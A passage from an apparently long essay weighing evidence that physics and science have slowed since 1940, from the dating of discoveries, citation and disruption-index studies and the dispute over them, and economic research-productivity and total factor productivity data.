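Dating the six discoveries by theory puts four in 1890–1940, two in 1940–1990 and none since 1990. Dating them by observation puts one, two and three in those periods. Physics appears to slow under the first rule and speed up under the second. These six discoveries exaggerate the effect because their theory and observation dates are far apart. Fission and the quantum Hall effect would fall in the same period under either rule.

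Both rules are also biased. Dating by theory makes recent decades look unproductive, because we don't yet know which of their predictions are right. Dating by observation favors periods when physicists had good predictions from earlier work and the money to test them. A compromise is to give half the credit to each date. The three periods then get 2.5, 2 and 1.5 discoveries. The last period is only 36 years long, so its rate is about the same as that of 1940–1990.

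Even two dates per discovery may not be enough. In 1974 astronomers found a pair of neutron stars orbiting each other, and over the next few years they saw the orbit shrink as expected if the stars were losing energy to gravitational waves. Someone who accepts that as the discovery of gravitational waves would count it in 1940–1990.

Writers rarely mention whether they date a discovery by its theory or its observation. The science writer Philip Ball, in The New World's *Critical Mass*, uses observation when he dates the proof of the Big Bang to about 1965, dark energy to 1998 and the Higgs boson to 2012. Chollet uses theory when he says that physicists had made all the big discoveries in quantum physics by 1930. Even by theory, he leaves out John Bell's 1964 proof that no theory in which objects have definite local properties can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Much of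 quantum information grew out of experiments on Bell's result.

### Has fundamental physics stalled?

Some of the strongest claims that physics has slowed come from people who study it closely. These claims are mostly about the search for deeper laws, and they date the start of the slowdown to the 1970s, well after Chollet's dividing line.

The physicist Lee Smolin argued in his 2006 book *The Trouble with Physics* that physicists knew no more for certain about the laws of nature than they had in the 1970s. He blamed this partly on the dominance of string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings and which nobody has managed to test. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in *Lost in Math* (2018) that theorists' taste for beautiful mathematics had misled them. Horgan quotes her in Scientific American as saying that they "just keep doing what they've been doing for 40 years".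 In the same article, the physicist Peter Woit says that Horgan's case about theoretical particle physics was already good in 1996 and has become stronger since.

Horgan complains in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?* that many physicists remain committed to strings and multiverses (collections of universes besides our own), which are "too small and large ever to be observed".

The experimental record since the 1970s supports much of this. The LHC found the Higgs boson but no elementary particle beyond the Standard Model. For years many physicists hoped that the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, would reveal new particles, because its measured magnetic strength differed from the prediction. Gabrielse and Venanzoni write that this hope is fading, since newer calculations agree much better with the measurement. They call the Standard Model both the great triumph and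 the great frustration of modern physics, because its predictions are extremely accurate but it can't account for how basic features of the universe emerged after the Big Bang.

The usual reply is that the search for deeper laws is only one part of physics. The physicist Philip Anderson made the classic case in his 1972 essay "More Is Different". He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could work out from those laws how large collections of particles behave. New kinds of behaviour appear at each level of complexity, and he held that finding the principles behind them is as fundamental as finding a new particle.

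The quantum Hall effect is a good example. Physicists had known the laws that govern electrons for 50 years, but they did not foresee that the resistance would change in such exact steps. Research on condensed matter has also influenced particle physics. Anderson's work on superconductors helped to inspire the theory of the Higgs boson, and the renormalisation group changed how physicists understand both boiling liquids and elementary particles. A history that counts only new particles and forces would leave out most of this, along with nearly all of astrophysics and quantum information.

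I think the reply is a convincing objection to the claim that physics as a whole has stalled, but it doesn't answer Smolin or Hossenfelder, who are talking about fundamental laws. The two sides can both be right, and they partly agree. Horgan thinks that research into emergent phenomena, the kind that interested Anderson, is science's best hope of escaping stagnation.

In 2012, Chollet anticipated something like Anderson's reply. He accepted that new fields, such as the one opened by the transistor, lead to new sets of discoveries. But he argued that each new field is harder to found than the last, so even though more fields appear over time, each has less impact and their combined effect grows only linearly. The history of physics doesn't offer an obvious test of this, because someone would first have to decide how much impact fields like condensed matter physics or quantum information have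 had.

### Exhaustion, harder experiments and bad organisation

Even if the search for fundamental laws has slowed, there are at least three possible reasons, and they have different consequences.

Physics might be exhausted, with few important laws left to find. The biologist Bentley Glass told Horgan in 1994 that discoveries as far-reaching as Darwin's would not come easily again because people had already made them. Likewise, physicists have already discovered relativity. But they know their present laws are incomplete because they can't explain what dark matter is, why neutrinos have mass or how gravity works at the smallest scales. So important laws probably remain to be found, though they could be beyond anyone's reach.

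Physics may instead have slowed because the experiments became too hard, which fits the record better. Physicists in the 1890s discovered radioactivity and the electron with equipment that fitted on a table, whereas finding the Higgs boson required a tunnel 27 kilometres long. Several of the major discoveries since 1990 came soon after a large new instrument began operating, which suggests that there was still more to find with better equipment. However, the Large Hadron Collider's failure to find further new particles could equally mean that there are none left to find at the energies it can reach.

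Small experiments can also run into difficulties. To test the Standard Model with the electron's magnetic strength, physicists need the value of another constant, and the two best measurements of it disagree by more than five standard deviations. Until physicists resolve that disagreement, a better measurement of the electron won't provide a correspondingly better test.

The third explanation is that physicists organise their research badly. Hossenfelder's complaint is an example, and she says the situation frustrates her because she believes there is more to discover. In The New World, Ball adds that young researchers have little incentive to take risks, funding panels prefer safe proposals, and scientists spend too much time applying for grants. These complaints are common and probably justified, but they apply to most of science, so they can't easily explain why the search for fundamental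 laws has slowed more than astronomy or condensed matter physics.

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko told Horgan that as easy discoveries become rarer, society puts more money into research and directs more of it towards predictable problems, which leaves individual scientists with less freedom. If he is right, harder science causes some of the bad organisation. I think harder experiments explain most of the slowdown in particle physics and organisation has made it somewhat worse, but we can't tell from the history how much each contributed.

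### What remains of the claim

Chollet's remark does not hold for physics as a whole. Precision and practical capability both improved more in 1940–1990 than in 1890–1940, and the range of phenomena explained can favour either period. The remark holds up well for fundamental laws, if we count the basic theories that all the others depend on. Moving the dividing line from 1940 to 1950 does not change this, because relativity and quantum mechanics took shape between 1900 and 1928. Dating them by observation instead of theory also makes little difference, because experimenters confirmed their main predictions within a few years.

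The claim that physics slowed after 1940 still rests on a comparison based on two theories. Revolutions this large are so rare that a long gap between them proves little about the trend. Nearly 180 years passed between Newton's laws in 1687 and Maxwell's equations in 1865, and a critic in 1850 could have used the same reasoning to conclude that fundamental physics was slowing down.

The record therefore supports at most the claim that physicists revised the basic laws of physics more deeply in 1890–1940 than in 1940–1990, and have revised them very little since the 1970s, even though far more people have been looking for new ones. This claim is narrower than Chollet's.

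## Counts, citations and wording of scientific papers

Any comparison of physics before and after 1940 depends heavily on how one rates relativity and quantum mechanics. Several researchers have also tried to measure the pace of progress from the tens of millions of papers scientists have written, by counting them, sorting the words in their titles and tracing which papers cite which. These methods need no panel of judges and cover ordinary research as well as famous discoveries, but most of the data start after 1940.

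### The number of papers

Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer of the statistical study of science, concluded in the late 1940s that science grows exponentially. But according to *Big and Small* (2010), he expected this growth to reach a ceiling, after which a change in technology might start a new burst, much as Kurzweil later argued.

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, estimate that the annual number of publications has grown by about 4.1% a year over the long run, doubling every 17 years. At that rate, each half-century produces about 7.5 times as many papers as the one before. If physics kept pace with the rest of science, it produced far more papers in 1940–1990 than in 1890–1940, even though the Second World War disrupted research at the start of the later period.

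An earlier study with the same main title, Bornmann and Mutz (2014), also seems to show acceleration. It counted how many references in papers published since 1980 went to works from each year back to 1650. In one fit, the count grows by 0.28% a year until about 1753, by 3.1% until about 1928, and by 9.35% until 2002. But scientists mostly cite recent work, so this method undercounts work from older periods, which weakens the sharp upturn just before 1940 as evidence against Chollet. The method also undercounts the newest papers, which had not had time to collect citations, so the fitted count falls by about 26% a year after 2002.

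Direct counts of papers avoid that problem, but, as Chollet complains, they mostly measure how many people work in a field. Clancy's evidence supports this, showing that the numbers of papers and authors grew at almost the same rate through the twentieth century. The number of papers per author stayed at around two for a hundred years and has risen in recent decades. Scientists who make fewer large discoveries can write more papers about small ones, and editors decide which are too small to publish.

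Paper counts in physics could easily extend to the years before 1940, because the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, has appeared since 1893, and several European journals are older. However, these counts would mainly reflect the number of physicists.

### The variety of topics in titles

Staša Milojević, an information scientist, looked for a measure that wouldn't grow just because the literature did. *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (2015) uses phrases in the titles of papers as a proxy for scientific concepts. A computer splits each title at punctuation marks and common words such as "with" or "using", and keeps at most the last three words of each phrase. "Protein measurement with the Folin phenol reagent" yields two phrases, "protein measurement" and "Folin phenol reagent". The computer collects 10,000 phrases from random titles in a given year and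 counts how many are different.

Clancy describes Milojević's 2022 update, which covers science as a whole. The number of distinct topics per 10,000 generally rose through the twentieth century, though unevenly between 1935 and 1975. Some time after the 1970s the rise slowed, then stopped, and recently the number has fallen slightly.

Scientists can still be finding new topics when the number of topics per 10,000 stays constant, because the literature keeps growing. Carayol, Lahatte and Llopis (2019) found that the total number of different keywords that authors attached to their papers kept rising between 1999 and 2013, but more slowly than the number of papers.

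The fixed sample size matters a great deal because longer texts repeat more words. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) divided the number of different words in each year's titles by the total number of words. This ratio fell by between 76.5% and 88% from 1945 to 2010, depending on the field, and much of the fall came before 1970. They took this as a sign that scientists were introducing fewer new ideas. But if vocabulary grew with the square root of the amount of text, ten times as many titles would lower the ratio by 68% without any change in how scientists write. By Milojević's measure, which keeps the sample size fixed, titles were generally becoming more varied in the decades when the ratio fell fastest.

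Park and colleagues also compared the verbs in paper titles. Common verbs included "produce", "determine" and "report" in 1950, and "improve", "enhance" and "associate" in 2010. This is weak evidence because the ten most common verbs made up only about 3% of all verbs in 1950 and 11% in 2010, and a fashion for using "based" in titles accounts for a good part of the 2010 figure.

Milojević's method needs only titles, so researchers could apply it to physics before 1940. They would probably have to combine several years of papers, since few journals then published enough in a year to supply 10,000 topics. The method would still measure breadth and not importance, because a new theory of space and time and a new type of vacuum pump would each add a few phrases to the count.

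### Turnover among the most cited papers

If a field keeps making large discoveries, new papers should regularly push old ones out of the list of the most cited. In 2021, Johan Chu and James Evans tested this in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, using 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014. For each field and year, they calculated the chance that a new paper would ever reach the field's most cited 0.1%.

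In small fields, a paper's chance of ever being among the 0.1% most cited was above 0.1%, which is possible only if the papers in that group change over time. The chance was lower in the largest fields. The 50 most cited papers also kept their places from year to year more often as a field grew. Chu and Evans think that researchers with too many papers to read fall back on the well-known ones, which makes it harder for a new idea to get noticed.

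Clancy takes the result as a sign that large discoveries have become harder to make, but he allows that a canon could form even if discoveries were as large as ever. Chu and Evans mostly compared fields by size, not by date. Fields usually grow over time, so the effects of size and date are difficult to separate.

This makes the measure unsuitable for Chollet's comparison, even if somebody extended it back to 1890. Physics was a small field then, and on Chu and Evans's account, that alone would have made its list of top papers change quickly.

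One simpler citation measure covers the years before and after 1940. Larivière, Archambault and Gingras calculated the share of citations that went to papers less than about five years old. The share rose from 1900 to 1955, apart from dips during the world wars, and then fell steeply. That looks like a slowdown that began 15 years after Chollet's dividing line. However, Clancy points out that the number of citations to recent work has hardly fallen. Scientists now write longer reference lists and cite more older papers, perhaps because the older papers are better or because the scientists are older.

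### The disruption index

The disruption index, also known as the CD index, measures whether later papers cite a work in place of its sources or together with them. Suppose a paper comes out in 1960. Over the next five years, F later papers cite it but none of its references, B papers cite both it and at least one of its references, and R papers cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Then

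CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index runs from −1 to 1. A high score suggests that the paper made its predecessors unnecessary, and a negative score suggests that researchers still needed them. The first column below shows an invented paper with 20 citations. The other two columns show how its score can change even if the paper's importance stays the same.

| Later papers | Complete record | More papers cite its references | Database has lost its references |
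|---|---|---|---|
| Cite only the paper (F) | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Cite both (B) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Cite only its references (R) | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| CD index | 0.20 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

A paper's score doesn't show how important it is. Two papers that led to Nobel Prizes have very different scores. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the electronic structure of matter scores −0.22, because physicists who used it also cited the theorem it was built on.

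Park and colleagues calculated the index for about 25 million papers published between 1945 and 2010, and for 3.9 million patents. The average for the physical sciences fell from 0.36 to 0. It fell most steeply in the early years and changed only modestly after about 1980. The decline remained when they restricted the sample to Nobel-winning papers or to leading journals.

These are averages per paper. The absolute number of highly disruptive papers stayed nearly constant from year to year, which would fit Chollet's view that science advances steadily while research productivity falls. Bentley and colleagues (2023), in *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?*, made the related objection that the average counts every paper equally. A paper with two citations and a score of −1 cancels out one with 1,000 citations and a score of 1.

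### Longer reference lists

Critics soon argued that the decline came from changes in how scientists cite. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, pointed out that the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. To see why this matters, divide the top and bottom of the formula by F + B:

CD = [(F − B) / (F + B)] / [1 + R / (F + B)]

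The top of this fraction always lies between −1 and 1, but the bottom has no upper limit. When papers cite more works, each paper's references collect more citations from unrelated papers. R then grows faster than F + B, and the index shrinks towards zero, as in the second column of the table.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, compared two imaginary papers to show the size of the effect. The papers differ only in how often other people cite one of their references. The one with citation rates typical of the 1980s scores 0.69 on the index, and the one with rates typical of the 2000s scores 0.45. They then analysed 7.8 million real papers from 1995 to 2015, controlling for the length of reference lists. The remaining trend was tiny, and disruptiveness rose slightly after 2005.

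Their calculation shows that the raw index is biased, but their analysis of real papers starts 50 years too late to explain the original result. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues, a group that includes all three researchers behind the 2023 study, reply that the steepest decline came between 1945 and 1990. They add that Petersen's team left out papers with fewer than ten references, which may have removed some of the most disruptive work.

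### Papers with no recorded references

A second group of critics found a more basic problem with papers that have no references listed in the database. B and R are both zero for such a paper, so it scores exactly 1 as soon as anybody cites it. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) discovered that a bug in plotting software had omitted 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from a graph in the 2023 study, although Park and colleagues had still included them in the averages.

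These papers were about 4% of the sample, but they were more common in the early years, and most other papers score close to zero. The physical sciences averaged 0.36 in 1945, which would result if 36% of papers had no recorded references and the rest averaged zero. When Holst and colleagues removed every paper with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared. The same happened in a separate collection of 461,359 papers from the American Physical Society (APS), which publishes the *Physical Review*.

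Holst and colleagues also took a random sample of 100 papers that had no recorded references in SciSciNet, an open database, and found that 93 of the originals did have references. They concluded that the falling curve mainly showed databases getting better at recording references.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had used bad data. The share of works without references was about three times as large in SciSciNet as in Web of Science, the commercial database behind the original study. About a fifth of the SciSciNet works that they could match to another database were not research, but items such as editorials, obituaries and reviews. The sample also contained *Sushi For Dummies* and books by Dr. Seuss. Web of Science held 48 of the critics' 100 papers and had references for 45 of those. This is a good answer to the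 claim that 93% of records without references are errors, at least for the original data.

It is still unclear how much of the decline is real. Park and colleagues ran the critics' statistical model, which treats papers without references separately, on the original data. The index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They call this large because the average paper scores 0.040 and the average Nobel-winning paper 0.131. But the unadjusted average for the physical sciences had fallen by 0.36, so the controls seem to account for most of the original decline. They also stress the result's high statistical significance, which is nearly inevitable with more than 22 million papers.

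The two sides also disagree about a test with randomised data. Park and colleagues had shuffled the citations while keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same. Holst and colleagues found that the average index fell almost as much in the shuffled data as in the real data, which suggests that the decline has little to do with what scientists chose to cite. Park and colleagues replied that shuffling largely preserves R, so the two averages would necessarily move together. Without R in the formula, the index declines in the real data and stays flat in the shuffled data. However, hardly any paper in the shuffled data cites both a work and its references, so the shortened index would stay close to 1 there whether or not science had changed.

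### The dispute in 2026

*Nature* published the critique on 12 August 2026, about three years after the critics submitted it, together with a reply by Park, Leahey and Funk (2026). The critique's title had become more cautious and now said that errors in the data "can partially drive" the decline. In less cautious press releases, VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, and INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that a large decline remains.

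The original authors can cite many other studies. Wu and colleagues list 105, most of which report a decline. One, by Yu and colleagues (2025), covers 114 million papers and finds a decline after checks for longer reference lists and missing references. Another, by Li and colleagues (2025), finds that the share of papers with a positive score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed stable. Disruptiveness rose in some cases, such as AI research after 2014.

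This evidence is weaker than the number 105 suggests. Many of the studies apply the same index to the same few databases, so they share its faults. The list even includes the critique by Holst and colleagues, because their statistical model shows a small negative trend. Some studies avoid these faults by not using citations, but they cover things like car models, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints, which have little bearing on physics.

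Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, blame part of the quarrel on Web of Science, whose owners did not allow the original authors to share the data. The critics say they reconstructed the dataset anyway, but Funk told The Economist they did it improperly. By October, Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, saw signs of a possible compromise but did not consider the dispute resolved.

Both sides accept that the raw average has fallen, that a paper without recorded references automatically scores 1 if anyone cites it, and that the original graph left such papers out. Both also find a downward trend after controlling for these papers, but they disagree about whether it is large enough to matter. Vincent Ginis, who led the critics' research, says in VUB's announcement that their correction doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. The finding that the number of highly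 disruptive papers has stayed stable is less certain than it seems, because the count includes papers with missing references.

### Physics before 1945

The 2023 study can't test Chollet's claim because its data start in 1945. Even a perfectly measured decline after 1945 would not show whether physics did better or worse in 1940–1990 than in 1890–1940.

Wu and colleagues list three studies that use the whole APS collection, which goes back to 1893. Liu and colleagues (2026) found a consistent decline that began in the 1940s, which matches Chollet's dividing date. Yang and colleagues (2023) used a version of the index that is less sensitive to the number of references and found that the decline began around 1960. Gebhart and Funk (2023) tried seven versions and found a downward trend in six. The choice between two reasonable formulas therefore moves the start of the slowdown by about 20 years.

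The APS data are also a poor record of early physics. German journals published most of the founding papers of quantum mechanics, as well as Einstein's papers on relativity, and the APS collection contains none of them. It records only citations from one APS paper to another. An American paper from 1926 that cited only German papers therefore appears to have no references, and it scores 1 if a later APS paper cites it. American physicists had more American papers to cite after the war, so the index would have fallen even if their research had been as original as before.

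Leaving out papers without references would solve that problem, but it would also remove some of the most original physics of the period that Chollet thought might have been the better one. Einstein's first paper on relativity cites no earlier papers. Park and colleagues note that the 1935 *Physical Review* paper by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, which introduced quantum entanglement, has no references either.

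Researchers could do better by adding the German, British and French journals and entering their references by hand. The index would then be a fair test of one kind of progress, the replacement of old theories by new ones. Physicists probably did more of that before 1940. But a low score for the later period wouldn't mean they had learned less, since work that extends quantum mechanics, as Kohn and Sham's did, tends to score low however useful it is.

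So far, the literature gives Chollet's claim about physics very little support and doesn't refute it. Paper counts and topics in titles, the easiest measures to extend back before 1940, show no slowdown at that date for science as a whole, but neither measures how important the discoveries were. The disruption index comes closer to measuring importance, but its data for physics before 1945 are too incomplete to trust.

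## Economic data on research productivity and world output

Both sides of the debate use economic records, which go back much further than citation databases. Chollet believes that discoveries get harder to make as a field advances, and economists can test a similar claim by dividing a technology's growth by the research that went into it. Believers in acceleration often cite the growth of the world economy, which researchers have estimated over thousands of years.

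### Steady growth from more and more research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat the growth rate of a technology as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = effective researchers × research productivity

The effective number of researchers is estimated as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by that number.

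"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its main example. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, which is growth of about 35% a year, compounded continuously.

| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in transistors per chip | 35% a year | 35% a year |
| Research effort (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Growth per unit of effort | 35 | 1.9 |

Measured by the chips alone, progress did not slow between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell by 94%. If chip firms had cut their 2014 research to its 1971 level, and growth had fallen in proportion, the next doubling would have taken 36 years instead of two.

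The chip data support Chollet's view that discoveries get harder to make. They don't obviously support his claim that exponentially growing resources bring only linear progress, because exponential growth in chip firms' research produced exponential growth in transistor counts. He could answer that we should count doublings instead of transistors. By that measure progress was linear, at about one doubling every two years.

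Bloom and colleagues reached similar conclusions elsewhere. Yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat kept rising, but research on these crops grew much faster. For heart disease and several types of cancer, the years of life saved per unit of research fell by factors of 1.2 to 25.3. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same percentage rate.

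To compare how quickly research gets harder in different fields, economists use a formula developed by Charles Jones, one of the four economists behind the study:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate, and if λ is close to 0, extra research adds almost nothing to it. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

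With λ set to 1, each doubling of transistor numbers took about 14% more research than the one before. The figures for the whole economy imply that once productivity had doubled, the country would need about nine times as much research to maintain the same growth rate.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, argues that these results depend on λ being well above zero, and that neither the 2020 paper nor its data provide evidence for this. If λ were close to zero, hiring more researchers would barely change growth, so measured research productivity would fall even if ideas were no harder to find.

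The exponent on research effort, λ, is probably not close to zero, since it is hard to believe that chip firms multiplied their research eighteenfold for almost no benefit. But it could easily be less than 1. If researchers duplicated each other's work enough to make λ one half, eighteen times as much research would have only about four times the effect. Chip research would still have become harder, but by much less than the headline figure.

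### What counts as one idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, make a more basic objection to Bloom and colleagues' assumption that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. The number of transistors added per year was 1,155,546 times as high in 2014 as in 1971, so if each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold rather than falling eighteenfold.

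Percentages seem the better unit for measuring progress in chips. Engineers who find a way to shrink every transistor raise the number that fit on a chip by the same percentage, whether the chip has thousands of transistors or billions. Not every improvement works like that, and Guzey and colleagues show that the choice of unit can matter even when the number of researchers stays the same. In their invented example, wheat yields grow by 3% a year in 1970 and 2% in 2010. Research productivity falls by a third if measured in percentages but rises by 80% if measured in bushels, because 2% of the much larger 2010 yield is more wheat than 3% of the 1970 yield.

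Bloom and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that a more accurate title might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" For medicine, though, they counted years of life saved rather than percentage growth, because life expectancy usually rises in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues reply that choosing a unit that makes past progress look constant decides the result in advance. Output is then flat by construction, so research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

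Life expectancy in the United States rose by an average of 0.38 years per year between 1900 and 1949, but by only 0.18 between 1950 and 2010. Chollet's description of medical progress as linear may fit either period, but on this metric progress slowed sharply between them. Guzey and colleagues add that the risk of dying rises steeply with age, so an extra year of life may take more ideas when people already live longer. Using a scale that accounts for this, they find that medical research productivity rose by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006.

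They also tried to overturn the eighteenfold rise in chip research without changing the unit.

| Adjustment | Rise in research effort, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Count all research at the main firms | 18-fold |
| Count only their research on semiconductors | 8-fold |
| Assume half of that now concerns products other than computer chips | 4-fold |
| Assume the average researcher is a quarter as productive, because talented people moved to software | No change |
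| Assume older, more bureaucratic firms make research half as effective | Half as much |

Bloom and colleagues made the reduction from 18 to 8 themselves. The later steps are assumptions, and Guzey and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that effort stayed constant. But their example shows that research productivity can fall for reasons other than a shortage of ideas. Bloom and colleagues tried to use wages to adjust for changes in talent, since less talented researchers should earn less. Guzey and colleagues say Bloom and colleagues gave no evidence that pay tracks talent closely enough.

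Bloom and colleagues replied in September 2021 that nothing in the essay was a strong argument against their main point. They agreed that ideas have no natural unit, which is why they study exponential growth. They also argued that if even linear growth requires exponentially growing research, exponential growth must be getting harder.

This reply works for exponential growth, which matters most for Kurzweil's argument, but it doesn't show that ideas in general are getting harder to find. *Ideas getting harder to find*, an essay for supporters of technological progress, points out that a growing need for research doesn't mean growth must stop. A country can keep growing if its research effort grows fast enough.

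### Does productivity measure innovation?

Studies of single technologies can't show whether research as a whole is becoming less productive, because research on one technology may reach diminishing returns while people invent new technologies that haven't yet reached them. Bloom and colleagues recognise this possibility and use total factor productivity to address it.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of economic output that measured labour and capital don't account for. If a country produces more with the same workers and machines, its TFP has risen. *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, an introduction for non-economists, describes TFP as roughly a technology multiplier. Economists calculate it indirectly, as what remains after they account for the expected contributions of labour and capital.

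Guzey and colleagues say that economists should never use total factor productivity (TFP) to measure innovation. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, average crop yields rose by 16%, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its output per person had doubled and few people would conclude that its technology had got worse.

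Recessions, badly run firms and poor use of workers all affect total factor productivity (TFP). Economic statistics also miss much of the value of free products. Wikipedia helped to put the printed *Encyclopaedia Britannica* out of business, which removed its sales from the statistics and added almost nothing in their place, even though far more people now use an encyclopaedia.

These examples show that TFP is a poor measure of technology over a decade or in a single country. They are weaker evidence against using it for the leading economy over a century, when recessions matter less. But free digital products could make TFP understate recent progress by an unknown amount.

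*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses firms' patents and growth in output per worker instead of total factor productivity. Over about four decades, patents per unit of research increased. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. But firms with a given growth in patents had less productivity growth in later years than in earlier ones.

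This evidence suggests that firms have become no worse at producing ideas, and that growth has become harder to achieve for some other reason. That conclusion assumes that a patent in 2020 represents as much new knowledge as one in 1980. If patents now represent less, firms would appear to produce more ideas while each idea contributed less to growth, which is what Fort and colleagues found. Chollet's complaint about patent counts therefore applies to this evidence too.

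### Growth by constant amounts

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, accepts total factor productivity (TFP) as a measure but argues that economists have misjudged how it grows. He finds that US TFP has risen by a constant amount since the Second World War, about 2.45% of its 1947 level each year, rather than by a constant percentage as textbook models assume. Since that amount is a smaller share of the total each year, the growth rate falls from 2.45% in 1947 to about 1.2% after 40 years and 1% after 60. Economists have spent decades trying to explain this slowdown, but on Philippon's account it needs no explanation because the annual gain never shrank.

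He tested the idea by fitting a straight line and an exponential curve to the data for 1947–1983 and using each to forecast 1984–2019. Both fitted the earlier period equally well, but the straight line gave much better forecasts. It also did better in all 23 countries with long records. However, constant gains don't rule out a real slowdown. Between 1947–1990 and 1991–2019, the average annual gain fell by more than half in the euro area and Japan, while it rose slightly in the United States.

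Growth may be linear because new ideas add to existing technology but don't multiply it. Barak replied to Chollet that scientists use each advance to make the next. Philippon explains why that isn't enough for exponential growth. If a better microscope helps scientists discover new drugs, people benefit once. For growth to be exponential, those drugs would have to help someone build better microscopes, and so on without end.

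Philippon also imagines that the productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. US output today would be about twice as large if ideas multiply productivity, and about 15% larger if they add to it. He finds the doubling implausible, but that is his intuition, and no data can show what would have happened.

Over a longer window, US TFP grew linearly from 1890 until about 1933, and linearly but much faster after that. With the 1890 level set to 1, the annual gain rose from 0.017 to 0.057. The following table applies those gains to Chollet's two periods and splits the later period in half.

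| Period | Gain in US TFP (1890 level = 1) | Percentage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1940 | 1.1 | 113% |
| 1940–1990 | 2.9 | 134% |
| 1940–1965 | 1.4 | 67% |
| 1965–1990 | 1.4 | 40% |

On Chollet's own dates, productivity accelerated whether we measure growth in absolute amounts or percentages. Within the later period, it grew by steady amounts, so its percentage growth rate fell. These data don't test his claim about physics, because people can take decades to put a discovery to use. Philippon links the change around 1933 to the spread of electricity and the internal combustion engine, both nineteenth-century inventions.

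For earlier centuries, Philippon estimated total factor productivity (TFP) from British output per person, assuming, among other things, that hours of work per person had not changed. He calls these assumptions "heroic", and there is evidence that British people did work more over time. The estimates show almost no growth until about 1650, slow linear growth until about 1830, and then a steeper line until the First World War. Productivity grew by constant amounts within each period but accelerated over the whole 370 years. Philippon suggests that in any given year there is a 0.5–1% chance that a technology as important as electricity will start a new, steeper line, or one every 100 to 200 years on average.

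In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested the idea more strictly. They started with a 90% probability that US TFP grows exponentially and a 10% probability that it grows by constant amounts. They then worked through the record from 1890, raising the probability of whichever model had made the better ten-year forecasts. The data up to 1960 did not clearly favor either model, partly because the break in the 1930s made growth look exponential. By 2022, the end of the record, the probability of constant amounts was close to 100%. The typical forecast error was 0.26 for constant amounts and 0.40 for exponential growth, again with the 1890 level set to 1.

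Jones and colleagues also found that professional forecasters' predictions matched the linear model better. The linear model also fit better in nearly all the other countries with long records, but China's record was ambiguous because its growth sped up around 1980. Jones and colleagues don't claim that TFP is exactly linear, and say they couldn't rule out a gentler upward curve than the exponential. In a later version of the paper, they limit their main claim to the United States and call growth there "conditionally additive".

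This is good evidence against steady exponential growth in US TFP since the 1930s. Using it to support Chollet, however, requires accepting TFP as a measure of progress. If Guzey and colleagues are right that TFP is a poor measure of innovation, linear TFP growth doesn't show that innovation was linear.

Philippon acknowledges that constant gains don't fully explain the fall in research productivity either. Part of the 41-fold fall disappears if we measure growth in absolute amounts instead of percentages. But the number of researchers has risen greatly, so each still accounts for a much smaller gain than before.

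Philippon's model predicts that output per hour will grow by larger and larger amounts even if TFP grows linearly, because rising TFP makes it worthwhile to invest in more machines and buildings, which raise output further. The percentage growth rate would still fall.

### World output since 10,000 BCE

Over thousands of years, growth in the world economy looks faster than exponential. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, examined estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE for Open Philanthropy. In its simplest form, his model is

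growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s is a constant. This is Ord's formula with r equal to B + 1, so growth is exponential if B is 0 and hyperbolic if B is above 0. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55. With that value, if output took 100 years to double, it would double again in about 68 years, then in 47, then in 32, and would pass every limit after about 315 years.

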